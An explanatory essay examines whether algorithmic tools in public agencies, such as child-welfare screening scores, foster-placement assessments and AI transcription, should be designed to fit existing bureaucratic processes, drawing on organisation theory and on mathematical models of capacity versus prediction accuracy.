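# Should algorithmic tools in public services be designed to fit the bureaucratic process around them?

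## What it means for a tool to fit a bureaucratic process

Public agencies use software to help their staff make decisions about people, such as whom to investigate, whom to house, which child needs a foster home and whose benefit claim looks wrong. A decision-support tool gives an official a score, category, recommendation or summary for a case that the official must still decide. Some tools apply a few written rules. Others are predictive risk models, which use past records to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a child's removal from home. Newer ones use large language models to draft or read case notes. The boundary of the category is vague. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) recount in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that a New York City task force on automated decision systems spent its first months arguing over what to include, such as Excel spreadsheets.

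Such tools are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by which over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk scores in decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Local governments have reason to buy software that seems objective and is supposed to do more for less money. Their funding from higher levels of government has shrunk, many states limit how much they can raise themselves, and residents can often trace an unpopular decision to a single office.

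Every algorithmic tool in public services becomes part of a bureaucratic process, meaning the steps an agency follows to handle a case, together with the procedures, budget, legal duties and staff routines involved. Designers must decide whether that process is worth fitting and how closely the tool should fit it.

### One case, from report to service

In a hypothetical case, a teacher notices that eight-year-old Daniel has come to school hungry for most of a week and calls the county's child-protection line. A call-taker writes down the report. The next step is screening, the decision whether a report or application goes forward to investigation or service. The screener could use a predictive risk model here, looking up the family to get a score that the model computes from past county records. If the score is low and the screener sends the report forward anyway, that is an override, a decision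 that departs from what the tool or the default rule recommends.

A caseworker now visits the flat. Caseworkers are front-line officials who deal with the public and decide or recommend what happens in people's cases. A transcription tool could record the conversation with Daniel's mother and draft the case note. If the concern proves real, Daniel may stay at home with support, or a court may place him in foster care. If he goes into foster care, a scored assessment could recommend what level of foster home he needs.

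The last stage is the service itself. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage at a large Canadian child-welfare agency, where the caseworker and family use the first 30 days to write a Service Plan with objectives, activities, reasons and dates. The researchers then tested whether language models could track progress against the plan from later case notes. The models could signal progress and gaps, but they missed the turns in a case that depend on social-work judgement, where practitioners would have wanted help.

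The screening score and the foster-care assessment serve different purposes. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register of government AI systems, distinguishes tools that help staff prioritise cases from tools that support one complex decision, for instance by finding precedents. A prioritising tool formally leaves the decision with the official, but it influences which file the official opens first.

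Agencies also repurpose tools, using them or their data for decisions they were not designed for. According to Levy and colleagues, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, combined its own records with those that schools and the child-welfare department had gathered to support pupils and families, and used them to list children it thought likely to turn to crime.

### Caseworkers and discretion

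Daniel's caseworker is a street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Lipsky's term in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion. Teachers, police officers, judges and many health workers are also street-level bureaucrats. Discretion is the room an official has to judge a case within the rules. One might expect better rules or better software to eliminate it.

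Lipsky thought this unlikely. Many situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and the public wants officials to be impartial but also to respond to the person in front of them. Discretion also sustains workers' self-respect and clients' belief that the worker can help them, which gives the service some legitimacy. Adding rules does not reliably help, because welfare rulebooks are so long and change so often that staff can only enforce them selectively.

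The rest of the theory concerns workload. Caseworkers ought to treat people as individuals, but Lipsky argues that the structure of the job makes this impossible. They have too many cases and too little time, so they ration services, take shortcuts and sort people into types. Across an office, these shortcuts add up to the policy that the public experiences in practice.

Lipsky describes a housing rule that failed much as a software tool might, because the office lacked the capacity to run it and employees did not share its purpose. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, adopted a fixed rule for assigning tenants. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. But staff had more applications than they could process properly,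 and many disliked sending people to projects where they did not want to live. They stretched the exceptions, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and lost other people's files. Project managers failed to report vacancies.

Lipsky built the theory from observations of American agencies and warned that it would not apply equally well to all of them. The theory gives designers a good idea of where to look for problems, but not of how large those problems will be.

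### Four parts of a process

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) divides bureaucratic processes into three parts: resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies. Lipsky's work gives a reason to split the administrative part in two, because an office's written procedures often differ from what its staff usually do. A tool can fit one of the resulting four parts and conflict with another.

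Procedures are the official steps, forms and deadlines. Some transcription tools fit them closely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* notes that these tools produce documents in the format existing public-sector systems use. A risk score that depends on facts from a home visit does not fit the screening step, because nobody has visited the home yet.

Fit also depends on the agency's budget and on its capacity, which is the number of cases it can act on in a period given its staff, money, places or housing. A fraud model that flags forty claims a week suits a team with time to check forty, but if it flags four hundred, most will go unchecked. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work out what ranking does when need exceeds supply. Under the simplest rule, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then moves down until the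 resource runs out. Suppose 300 people apply for 50 homes, with 40 of them in the top category and 60 in the second. All 40 get a home, and so does one in six of the second group. The 200 people in lower categories get nothing, even if the tool distinguishes finely between them.

The law determines who must decide, what data the agency may use, and what reasons it owes the person affected. A tool that lists the facts behind its recommendation suits an agency that must explain its refusals, but a score whose formula the vendor keeps secret does not. Authority is harder to settle, because a tool that is officially advisory can in practice determine the outcome. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines this problem in Avola, a benefits tool that, according to its entry in a public algorithm register, leaves the final decision to caseworkers. In one scenario, an automatic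 data check fails, and a caseworker who has come to regard the software as objective misses the error. The paper is a hazard analysis, so it shows how this safeguard could fail but not how often it does.

Staff routines are the ways people habitually do their work. Analysts commonly start with the highest-risk case, so a triage tool that lists that case first fits their routine. A form that caseworkers must complete on a laptop during the visit does not fit if they are used to listening first and writing up afterwards.

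### Process fit, and what it is not

Organisation theorists have rival accounts of fit. As a working definition, process fit is the degree to which a tool's inputs, output, timing and authority match what the surrounding process can supply, use and lawfully act on. For the screening score in Daniel's case, the inputs are the records the screener can reach during a phone call. The score has to bear on a choice the screener really has, arrive before that choice is made, and carry a weight the law allows.

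Fit therefore depends on both the tool and where it is used, so two tools with almost the same statistics can fit differently. Liu and colleagues compare predicting whether a defendant will reoffend with predicting whether a patient will return to hospital. The prediction problems are nearly identical, but the judge sees a score before deciding on release, and an error can keep someone in jail awaiting trial. The hospital's score arrives after discharge, when staff are deciding what follow-up to offer, so an error affects whether they steer a patient towards extra help.

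A tool can predict accurately and still not fit the process around it, though accuracy is the quality people most often mistake for fit. Suppose 100 children enter care in Daniel's county in a year, and an assessment correctly recommends specially trained foster homes for 30 of them. The county has only eight such homes, so 22 of the recommendations can't be followed. Staff will probably cope through repair work, the extra and often unrecorded work that makes a badly fitting tool usable. They phone around for beds, keep a private list of vacancies, and write a justification for whatever they find. The example is close to a real one. At a midwestern US agency with four such tools, half of the 20 staff whom Saxena and colleagues interviewed described one that recommended a level of foster care that was seldom possible because good homes were scarce.

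Staff acceptance is different again, since staff can like a tool that makes serious mistakes. British social workers have taken to AI transcription, and by early 2025 one product was in use at 85 local authorities, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. For the study behind that article, the Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities, along with senior staff, the news site DIGIT reports. Many described real time savings. The study also found "hallucinations", statements that the software had made up, and CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a British charity, mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often. Most of the councils' own evaluations would not show this either, because they concentrated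 on productivity measures such as time saved. Good procedural fit may make the problem worse, since a tired caseworker has less reason to stop and read a draft that already fits the official form.

Rate of use is also a poor measure of fit. If a statute requires an assessment for every child, use will be close to 100% whether or not the assessment suits the work, while a tool for rare emergencies may fit very well and go unused most of the year. Legal compliance is a better measure, because a tool fails part of the definition if the agency cannot lawfully act on its output. But a lawful tool can still produce its score a day after the decision, or recommend a service with no vacancies.

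### Five design policies

Fit is not always desirable. A tool designed to fit the routines of Boston's housing clerks would have kept the projects segregated. Designers and agencies can adjust the tool, the process, both or neither. To compare these options, they need to agree on what makes a decision better, and Liu and colleagues point out that this is often contested. Even so, five policies are worth comparing.

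1. Fit the tool to the existing process. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) sets out the reasoning: the algorithm is the most flexible element, the one that designers can change directly, so they should design it to balance discretion and process. Evidence for this policy would be tools of similar accuracy that serve the public better where they match the process more closely.

2. Change the process to suit the tool. An agency might hire investigators, move a decision point or rewrite its forms. Levy and colleagues relay a criticism of the "procurement mindset", in which an agency buys software to perform an existing function and overlooks how the purchase may change the way it understands its job. An agency that follows this policy makes such changes on purpose. It would gain support from a tool that achieves little within the old steps and much more within new ones, provided the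 new steps alone do not explain the gain.

3. Change both together. In education, Liu and colleagues report, showing risk scores to students and schools without extra resources can hurt more than help, and they see promise in developing the support alongside the model. The evidence to look for is joint redesign that beats either change alone. That is a demanding comparison, because it needs agencies, or offices within one agency, that have tried each.

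4. Put accuracy first. Since the 1950s researchers have compared statistical prediction with human judgement, and the studies that Liu and colleagues review find that models do better on average when both have the same information. Where that holds and no human has to make the final decision, they expect automation to perform better than people. This policy would gain support if improvements in accuracy carried through to better outcomes across agencies with very different processes.

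5. Build no tool. Levy and colleagues call this a choice so basic that governments may overlook it, and add that even the best available model can have an unacceptable level of error. The comparison is with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term that Liu and colleagues take from earlier work on housing vouchers for what an agency would do without a model, such as sorting applicants by hand into priority categories. The policy would gain support if the old method did as well, or if the same money did more good elsewhere. In Daniel's county that means setting the cost of a placement tool against the cost of recruiting and training more foster parents.

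## What organisation theory says about fit

The idea that technology should fit the organisation using it comes largely from research in British coal mines around 1950. Later theorists applied it to office software, government computer systems and, more recently, algorithms that make decisions about people. They differ on what has to fit what, which affects whether designers should start from an agency's existing process.

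### Coal mining and joint optimisation

Before mechanisation, British miners worked in small groups, each responsible for the whole job on a short stretch of coal. Longwall mining put around forty men on one long face and split the job across three shifts. One shift cut the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the equipment forward. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of the change in 1951. As Trist (1981) recounts in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, mechanisation gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. Output did not keep pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism in the industry averaged 20%.

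Bamforth had also found a seam in South Yorkshire where the miners used modern methods but had gone back to working in self-managing groups. They swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with very little supervision, few were absent, and output was high. The regional coal board did not want this in the 1951 paper because it was tightening managerial control and feared that independent groups would weaken that control.

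Trist concluded that a workplace is a sociotechnical system of people and equipment, and that both its economic performance and its workers' satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between the two. His colleague Fred Emery later restated this as joint optimisation. Equipment follows natural laws and people have their own purposes, but the work requires both, so an organisation that perfects one separately ends up with a worse whole. Emery's version is more demanding because it treats both the work and the machine as open to change, whereas a match can be achieved by adjusting only the machine. The founding theory of fit therefore supports redesigning tool and process together more than it supports fitting a tool to the existing process.

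The best evidence for it is a comparison in *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, of two longwall panels, or work areas, that used the same cutting technology in the same seam at neighbouring pits. In the "conventional" panel, each group did one task for its own pay, while in the "composite" panel, 41 men rotated between tasks and shared their pay equally.

| | Conventional | Composite |
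|---|---|---|
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Working time spent on extra tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Daily cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the panel first lost a cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

On the conventional panel, most of the extra work was work that one group made for another. Management paid the coal cutters by the yard, so they had no reason to care if they left some coal behind for the next shift to dig out. The next shift didn't object, because management paid separately for that digging.

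Trist and colleagues acknowledge that a single pair of panels can show the direction of the effect but not its size. The two panels also differed in pay, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of how they divided the work. A second comparison, between two composite panels with the same pay agreement, helps a little. One panel rotated its men much more freely. It extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8%, against 10% for the other. These differences are small, so rotation alone probably explains little of the gap in the table, and shared pay and shared responsibility may explain a lot.

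In a public agency, each team's target plays the role that pay played for the miners. If managers in Daniel's county, from the previous section, judge the screening team on speed, the team has little reason to collect facts that only the investigator will need. A tool that helps screeners work faster fits their routine and their target, but could make more work for everyone after them.

Unlike a mine's output, a child-protection team's work can't be weighed. Emery wanted to reserve the term "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment to produce something, and to exclude those whose main job is to maintain social norms. Trist puts hospitals in a mixed category. Courts and welfare agencies seem at least as mixed, so it is unclear how far the mining results apply to them.

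The new arrangements did not last, despite their better results. In the East Midlands, self-managing groups had reached unusually high productivity when the union negotiated special pay for the men who ran the new machines. This split the groups, bonuses for other classes of worker split them further, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, give a rather different account, in which miners' groups kept their autonomy through new machines and new pay systems until they lost it to full automation with built-in surveillance. The two accounts differ on how much damage the early machinery did, but in both, control of the work depended on more than the machinery.

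### Users, tasks and agencies

The theory of task-technology fit is about individual users. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) combined research on whether people use a system with research on whether it suits their work. They proposed that a system improves someone's performance only if that person uses it and it fits the task. A case-search tool that staff ignore has no effect, and one they use daily may still slow them down if it returns the wrong kind of case.

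Data from over 600 people in two companies moderately supported the model. But the respondents rated both the fit of their systems and their own performance, and someone who likes a system may rate both highly. *Task-Technology Fit* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) classifies the model as a theory of individuals, which limits its use for public services. Under the model, a caseworker who closes files faster counts as performing better, regardless of what happens to the families involved.

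The FITT framework ("Fit between Individuals, Task and Technology") adds a third relationship, the match between user and task. Elske Ammenwerth, Carola Iller and Cornelia Mahler published it in 2006, after a three-year study of how nurses in a German university hospital took up a documentation system. They argued that earlier models covered only the matches between user and technology and between technology and task. A newly hired screener with no training in recognising neglect, for example, is a poor match for the task, and no change to the software will fully make up for that. The agency could train the screener, simplify the task or redesign the tool. Ammenwerth and her colleagues could describe every adoption problem they found in terms of the three relationships. The framework is therefore useful as a checklist but weak as a theory, because it is hard to imagine a problem that could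 not be described this way.

Richard Heeks, who studies information systems in developing countries, applied a similar idea to whole agencies. His "design-reality gap" is the difference between what a system's design assumes about the place where people will use it and what that place is actually like. He measures the gap on seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management systems, and other resources such as time and money. An assessor scores each from 0 (no gap) to 10, and a higher total means a higher risk of failure. Gaps are often large when a government buys a system built for private firms, or when one country imports a system designed for another.

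Heeks's approach covers much of what the previous section called process fit. One weakness, which any scoring system for fit probably shares, is that adding up the scores treats the dimensions as interchangeable. A project that scores 10 out of 70 looks safe even if all ten points come from one fatal problem, such as data the agency can't obtain. A score of zero is not obviously good either, because a system that matches an agency in every respect, including its objectives and ways of working, doesn't require anyone to work differently.

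### Algorithms and unfamiliar cases

None of these theories is specifically about software that makes or recommends decisions about people. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) applies Lipsky's account of front-line officials to algorithms that do similar work. An official can reconsider what a rule is for before deciding a case that policymakers didn't foresee. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, and its developers can correct that boundary only after it has produced a bad decision.

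Their clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company allowed such photographs, and its moderators had to decide whether one still counted if the baby wasn't eating, or if the child was no longer a baby. The moderators argued over the purpose of the rule and settled on an interpretation, whereas a trained classifier labels the same photograph without considering what the rule is for.

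Alkhatib and Bernstein think collecting more data helps very little with rare cases, because some combinations of circumstances are so unusual that a dataset a hundred times larger might contain only one more example. Sending uncertain cases to a human is not enough either, because the algorithm may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose Daniel's family had just moved to the county after a flood destroyed their home. The screening model might give them a low score because they have no local records, without flagging the case as unusual.

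The authors therefore recommend letting people appeal, ideally to someone who had no part in the original decision. They also suggest showing people the earlier cases that the algorithm treated as similar to theirs, so that people can explain how their own case differs. The authors concede that practical obstacles may rule this out. Appeals also use up an agency's capacity.

This theory describes models whose boundaries are fixed in advance. Language models can reason in writing about an unfamiliar case before they answer, so the contrast is weaker for newer tools than it was in 2019. But a caseworker who finds a better reading of a rule will apply it to the next family, whereas a language model will usually start afresh unless someone writes the new reading down and includes it in the model's input.

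A bigger gap in the theory is that most public-sector tools don't decide alone. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a state-owned industrial monopoly, where detailed rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers knew how to fix the machines, so they gained a great deal of power over when and how repairs happened. Crozier argued that strict rules move discretion to wherever uncertainty remains.

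Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that algorithms do the same, and they reinterpret three earlier studies to show where discretion goes. In American criminal courts, discretion stayed with judges, who had the standing to interpret risk scores and often ignored or openly criticised them. On online platforms for small paid tasks, automated checks replaced the supervisor, and workers had to learn from each other which answers the software would accept.

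The third study concerns housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where one algorithm scored applicants from a survey and another matched high scorers with vacant homes. Discretion moved to the people who collected the data. Some interviewed applicants in formal settings and others in shelters where the applicant knew and trusted the staff, so the same person could score low at one agency and high at another. *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems*, a later article by Pääkkönen, adds that agencies also read the scores differently. In some parts of the city a high score more or less meant getting a flat, while in others staff took it as a sign that the applicant could not live independently and turned the applicant down.

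Pääkkönen concludes that an algorithm's inflexibility does the most harm when the routines around it are badly coordinated. This complicates the idea of fit, because the Los Angeles tool may have fitted each agency's way of working reasonably well even though those ways of working didn't fit together. The evidence is illustrative, since the cases were chosen to show discretion surviving automation. It supports the claim that discretion can move in this way, but not that it always does or that as much discretion remains afterwards.

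### The argument for fit, premise by premise

Nobody in this literature sets out the full argument for designing public-sector tools around the existing process. The argument seems to need six premises, some much safer than others.

1. **A tool affects the public only through the process around it.** This is close to certain for advisory tools. It largely holds for automated ones as well, since someone has to enter the data and some service has to follow the decision.

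2. **The process limits what anyone can do with the tool's output.** The two mining panels are good evidence, as the same technology did far better under one way of organising the work than under another. The shortage of specialist foster homes in Daniel's county is a harder limit.

3. **When a tool and a process clash, the public usually loses.** Staff may ignore the tool, do repair work or follow it to a bad result. This is plausible but has exceptions, because a caseworker who works around a bad recommendation is doing the family a favour.

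4. **The loss from poor fit is greater than whatever the designer gives up to improve it.** Suppose an accurate tool points to a better decision in 20 cases out of 100, but staff can act on only 8 of them. A cruder tool finds 12, and staff can act on 10. The cruder tool does more good. If the agency then hires enough people to act on 15 of the first tool's recommendations, the accurate one wins easily. Theory cannot supply these numbers.

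5. **The existing process is worth keeping.** Otherwise a tool that fits it well will help the agency do the wrong thing more efficiently.

6. **The process will stay much the same for long enough.** A tool takes time to build and buy, and by then the procedures it was designed for may have changed.

The best-known objections are to the last two premises. Even if both objections are wrong, the argument could still fail at the fourth premise, as advocates of putting accuracy first would expect.

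### Redesigning the work first

Michael Hammer, an American management writer, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1990 that companies were wasting computers on procedures designed before computers existed. His main example was the accounts department at Ford, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Its clerks spent much of their time sorting out mismatches between the purchase order, the record of what had arrived and the supplier's invoice. Ford first expected new systems and some streamlining to cut the staff by about 20%. It then abolished invoices, whereas a tool designed to fit the old process would only have helped clerks match them. Workers at the loading dock checked each delivery against the order on a computer, which arranged payment if the two agreed, and the department shrank by 75%.

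The mining study supports Hammer and shows a risk in designing tools by asking staff what they need. On the conventional panel, more than two-thirds of cycles ran late, yet the managers recommended it to the researchers as "very normal and well established". Trist and colleagues observe that people had come to accept its performance as natural. A designer who interviewed those managers would have built a tool to suit a process that wasn't working.

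In public services the damage can be worse than inefficiency. The usual example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which risk scoring fed into a punitive system for recovering payments from families.

Defenders of fit can reply that process fit covers only what an agency can lawfully act on. That excludes tools built around illegal practices, but not tools built around the many bad processes that are legal. A better reply is that agencies have less freedom than Ford to remove steps. Ford and its suppliers could agree to do without invoices at no loss to anyone else. A hearing or a waiting period may look equally redundant to benefits staff, but it often exists to protect the claimant, and the office has no right to abolish it.

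Redesign also goes wrong. Trist describes a British steel company that was about to build the most modern steelworks in Europe and planned an entirely new organisation for it, which managers, foremen and shop stewards would work out together in a series of workshops. The site was marshier than expected, construction ran late, costs rose enormously, and the workshops never took place. In the rush to open, the company brought back all the old roles and practices, which turned out badly. An agency that buys a tool for a process it intends to have next year runs the same risk.

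These replies show that redesign is sometimes forbidden and often risky, but they don't show that an existing process is worth keeping. Hammer's objection therefore defeats the simple argument that designers should fit the tool to whatever process they find. The argument still holds for the parts of a process that the law requires or that serve the public well, and someone has to decide which parts those are before the design starts.

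### Fit as a moving target

Research on American schools in the 1970s produced a different objection. Paul Berman and Milbrey McLaughlin studied federally funded teaching projects for the RAND Corporation and found that the successful ones went through "mutual adaptation", in which teachers changed the project and the project changed how they taught. Dorothy Leonard-Barton, a business researcher, reported a similar pattern in 1988 among companies introducing new technology. If successful introductions work this way, a tool's fit at launch may be a poor guide to its fit a year later.

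Fit is also hard to interpret when it is measured once a tool is in use. If researchers find that the tool suits an agency's work a year after launch, the designers may have understood the work well, or the staff may have rearranged their work to suit the tool. Such rearranging isn't necessarily bad, but it is no evidence for designing around the process.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, reaches a similar view of current AI systems. Managers' rules are only partly put into practice, workers use tools in ways their designers never intended, and the process of combining practices and tools is never finished. According to Pääkkönen, adaptation is also uneven because people's routines can evolve to deal with new circumstances, while algorithms are often hard to change. A tool that fits well at first will therefore fit less well over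 time unless someone maintains it, and in the meantime staff will do most of the adapting.

A textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, suggests how this happens. In 1953 its workers reorganised themselves into groups, each responsible for a set of looms, and got better results than anyone expected. Trist reports that the sheds with automatic looms kept the system and their high performance. The sheds with non-automatic looms slowly returned to the old ways, as training lapsed and new middle managers arrived who knew little about how the system had begun.

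The natural reply is that designers can still fit a tool to a process that changes. Some parts of a public process change slowly, such as the requirement for a court to approve a foster placement. Others, such as eligibility rules, change all the time. A sensible designer would build the slow parts into the tool and leave the fast ones as settings that the agency can change without going back to the vendor. The agency would need to keep paying for maintenance after the launch and check periodically whether staff have started doing repair work. This seems a good answer to the objection, though it changes what designers are aiming for, since a tool that fits slightly less well on the first day but is easy to adjust may be the better choice.

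In the school research, Berman and McLaughlin also distinguished mutual adaptation from "co-optation", in which schools altered a project until it matched what they already did and the teachers changed nothing. A co-opted project would score very well on most measures of fit, so good fit is not always a sign of success.

### What theory cannot settle

Theories of fit are much better at explaining failures than at predicting them. After a project fails, anyone can find a gap between its design and the agency, because every project has one. To test the theories properly, assessors would score the fit of several tools before launch, then check whether those scores predicted results better than the tools' accuracy did.

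Theory also leaves open whose results should count. The mining researchers measured output and absence, and Goodhue and Thompson measured the performance of the people using the system. Neither had to consider anyone like Daniel's mother, who doesn't use the screening tool, has no say in its design and may never learn that it exists. A tool could meet every standard of fit in this section, please the staff and speed up the work while leaving her family worse off. Only evidence about what happens to families would reveal this.

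## Mathematical models of budgets, capacity and overrides

The argument for fit depends partly on whether an agency loses more by using a tool that doesn't suit its process or by accepting a less accurate one that does. Organisation theory can't make this comparison, but mathematical models offer a rough way to do so. They treat a public service as a limited number of places, and a tool as a method of choosing who gets them. Although this leaves out a great deal, it lets an agency compare the value of greater accuracy with the value of hiring staff or renting flats.

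### Better predictions or more places

Suppose 10,000 people could use a support service, but the agency can only afford to serve 500. The agency doesn't know how much each person would benefit, so it predicts this from its records and serves the 500 people with the highest predictions. With extra money, it could pay for more places or for better data to improve its predictions. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares these options using the prediction-access ratio, which is the welfare gained by serving slightly more people divided by the welfare gained by predicting slightly better. If the two improvements cost the same, a ratio above 1 favours more places.

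To calculate it, we need a measure of how accurate the predictions are. This is usually explained variance, the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. It is 0% for guesswork and 100% for perfect predictions.

Suppose the benefits follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The agency serves 5% of people and its model explains 20% of the variance. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit, r, is the square root of 0.20, or 0.447. The cut-off that leaves 5% of a bell curve above it is 1.645, and the height of the curve there is 0.1031. Average welfare across the whole population is r times that height:

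0.447 × 0.1031 = 0.0461

If the agency serves 6% of people instead, the cut-off moves down to a point where the curve's height is 0.1191, and average welfare rises by 0.0071. If it keeps serving 5% but its predictions explain 21% of the variance, r rises to 0.458 and average welfare rises by only 0.0011. The gain from serving more people is about 6.3 times the gain from better prediction.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of capacity. Gains are totals for the 10,000 people, in standard deviations of benefit.

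| Share served | Gain from one more point of capacity | Gain from one more point of explained variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 3 | 33 |
| 5% | 71 | 11 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 56 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 23 | 38 | 0.6 |

When places are very scarce, the people just below the cut-off would benefit nearly as much as those just above it, so adding places for them does a lot of good. Better predictions can only improve who gets the few existing places. As capacity grows, the next person in line has less to gain and predictions affect more decisions, so accuracy eventually becomes the better investment.

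Costs can reverse the answer. Suppose each extra place costs $2,000, so one more point of capacity, or 100 places, costs $200,000. At a ratio of 6.3, improving prediction is the better buy only if a point of explained variance costs less than about $32,000. Adding a question to the application form might cost $5 per person, or $50,000 in total. If the answers raise explained variance by one point, the agency should buy places instead, but if they raise it by two points, it should add the question. The agency could measure the gain by trying the question on a sample of applicants. It should also count what Liu and colleagues call the total cost of ownership, which includes developing and maintaining the model.

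For agencies that serve fewer than 5% of people, Perdomo's main theorem puts the ratio at roughly r divided by the share served. When the average benefit is small, the exact value lies between a quarter of that figure and the full figure. The theorem measures better prediction as a step in r rather than in explained variance, which changes the numbers slightly. The ratio is usually larger still when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether someone finds a job. If few people would benefit and the agency serves only a small share of them, it should generally add places until it can serve about as many people as would benefit, and only then work on its predictions.

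The theorem assumes that the average person benefits. The worked example sets the average benefit to zero, which means the service would harm half the population, so the example is less favourable to expansion. If the average benefit were half a standard deviation, the ratio at 5% capacity would be about 11.

Perdomo limits the results to cases where costs are known, the model has the right form, and the service is good for most recipients, such as vaccines, cash transfers or tutoring. The last condition excludes many of the tools that public agencies use. A child-protection investigation or a fraud check can harm a family that has done nothing wrong. In Daniel's county, one more point of capacity at the screening stage would mean visiting more families with lower scores, and the theorem does not imply that this would help them.

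For services that do qualify, the results weaken the case for putting accuracy first, at least where places are scarce. They don't support fitting the tool to the existing process either, because they usually imply that the process should be expanded to serve more people. They are more useful to designers when the budget really is fixed. For example, if an office can serve only 5% of applicants, its designers should concentrate on distinguishing between people near the cut-off.

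### Finding the people who are worst off

Many agencies want to reach the people in greatest need, whether or not they would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts the ratio to this aim by measuring welfare as the share of the worst-off group that the agency finds. The paper assumes that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, and that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm.

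They conclude that prediction is a "first and last-mile effort". The first improvements over guesswork are very valuable. The last ones before perfect prediction are too, if the agency can screen exactly as many people as the target group contains. In between, capacity usually matters more. A small increase in capacity finds at least as many people in the target group as an equal increase in explained variance when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variance, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency screens no more people than the group contains. Most real programmes probably meet these conditions.

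Real data don't follow bell curves, so the researchers also tested the idea on German labour-market records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed, and it explained 15% of the variance. About 15% of spells lasted over a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predictions would have found 28% of these cases, and one that screened 25% would have found 56%. Finding three-quarters would have required screening about 40% of all jobseekers.

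The researchers also compared the full model with a decision tree only four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. The tree found between 1% and 8% fewer of the high-risk jobseekers, depending on capacity, and an office could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people. This is fairly good evidence that a simple tool can be worth its loss of accuracy, since caseworkers can understand the tree and it resembles the priority categories many offices already use. But the study used historical records, so it can't show whether caseworkers would use the tree better than the full model, or whether the people it found would have got jobs sooner.

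### Choosing the whole programme

Besides accuracy and capacity, an agency chooses what data to collect, how much help each person gets and what counts as success. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as choices to optimise together, and call this meta-design. Their method estimates the welfare that the best targeting rule could achieve under each combination of choices. These estimates form a "welfare surface", where height represents welfare and each horizontal direction represents a design choice.

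The prediction-access ratio compares the slope of this surface in two directions. A planner can make the same comparison between any other pair of adjustable parts, such as the size of a payment and the number of people who get it. The planner then considers costs. If a programme is making the best use of its budget, the last dollar spent on each part should buy the same amount of welfare. Otherwise, the planner can increase welfare by moving money from one part to another.

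The researchers applied the method to a hypothetical cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. Such programmes estimate poverty from short household surveys, which cost about $13 each, and pay the households that seem poorest. In this case, each payment was $100 a year, and the planner had to decide how many households to survey and how many to pay.

When the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, adding one percentage point of capacity helped far more than adding one point of survey coverage, but it cost about eight times as much. A typical programme, which surveys 20% of households and pays 5%, had roughly the right balance between the two.

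The researchers then changed the aim, using a standard economic formula in which money matters more to poorer people, so that a household with half the consumption of another gains about eight times as much from a small payment. Under this formula it matters a great deal which poor households the programme finds, and this reversed the advice. The typical programme should have surveyed more households and paid fewer, and a new programme should have spent much of its early budget on data.

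Only the definition of success had changed, while the technology and the population stayed the same. This is a problem for any measure of how well a tool fits a budget, because two officials who disagree about whom the programme is for could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. They would need to settle that disagreement before asking anyone to build or improve a tool.

The same paper again uses data on German jobseekers, this time divided into five groups. Most of the benefit of prediction came from one group, people's past dealings with the employment agency, and the other four added little. A designer could therefore start with a simple rule based on that history, which would also require little from the office's records. The paper has no real figures for the cost of linking the other data, so it can't show at what cost linking them would be worthwhile.

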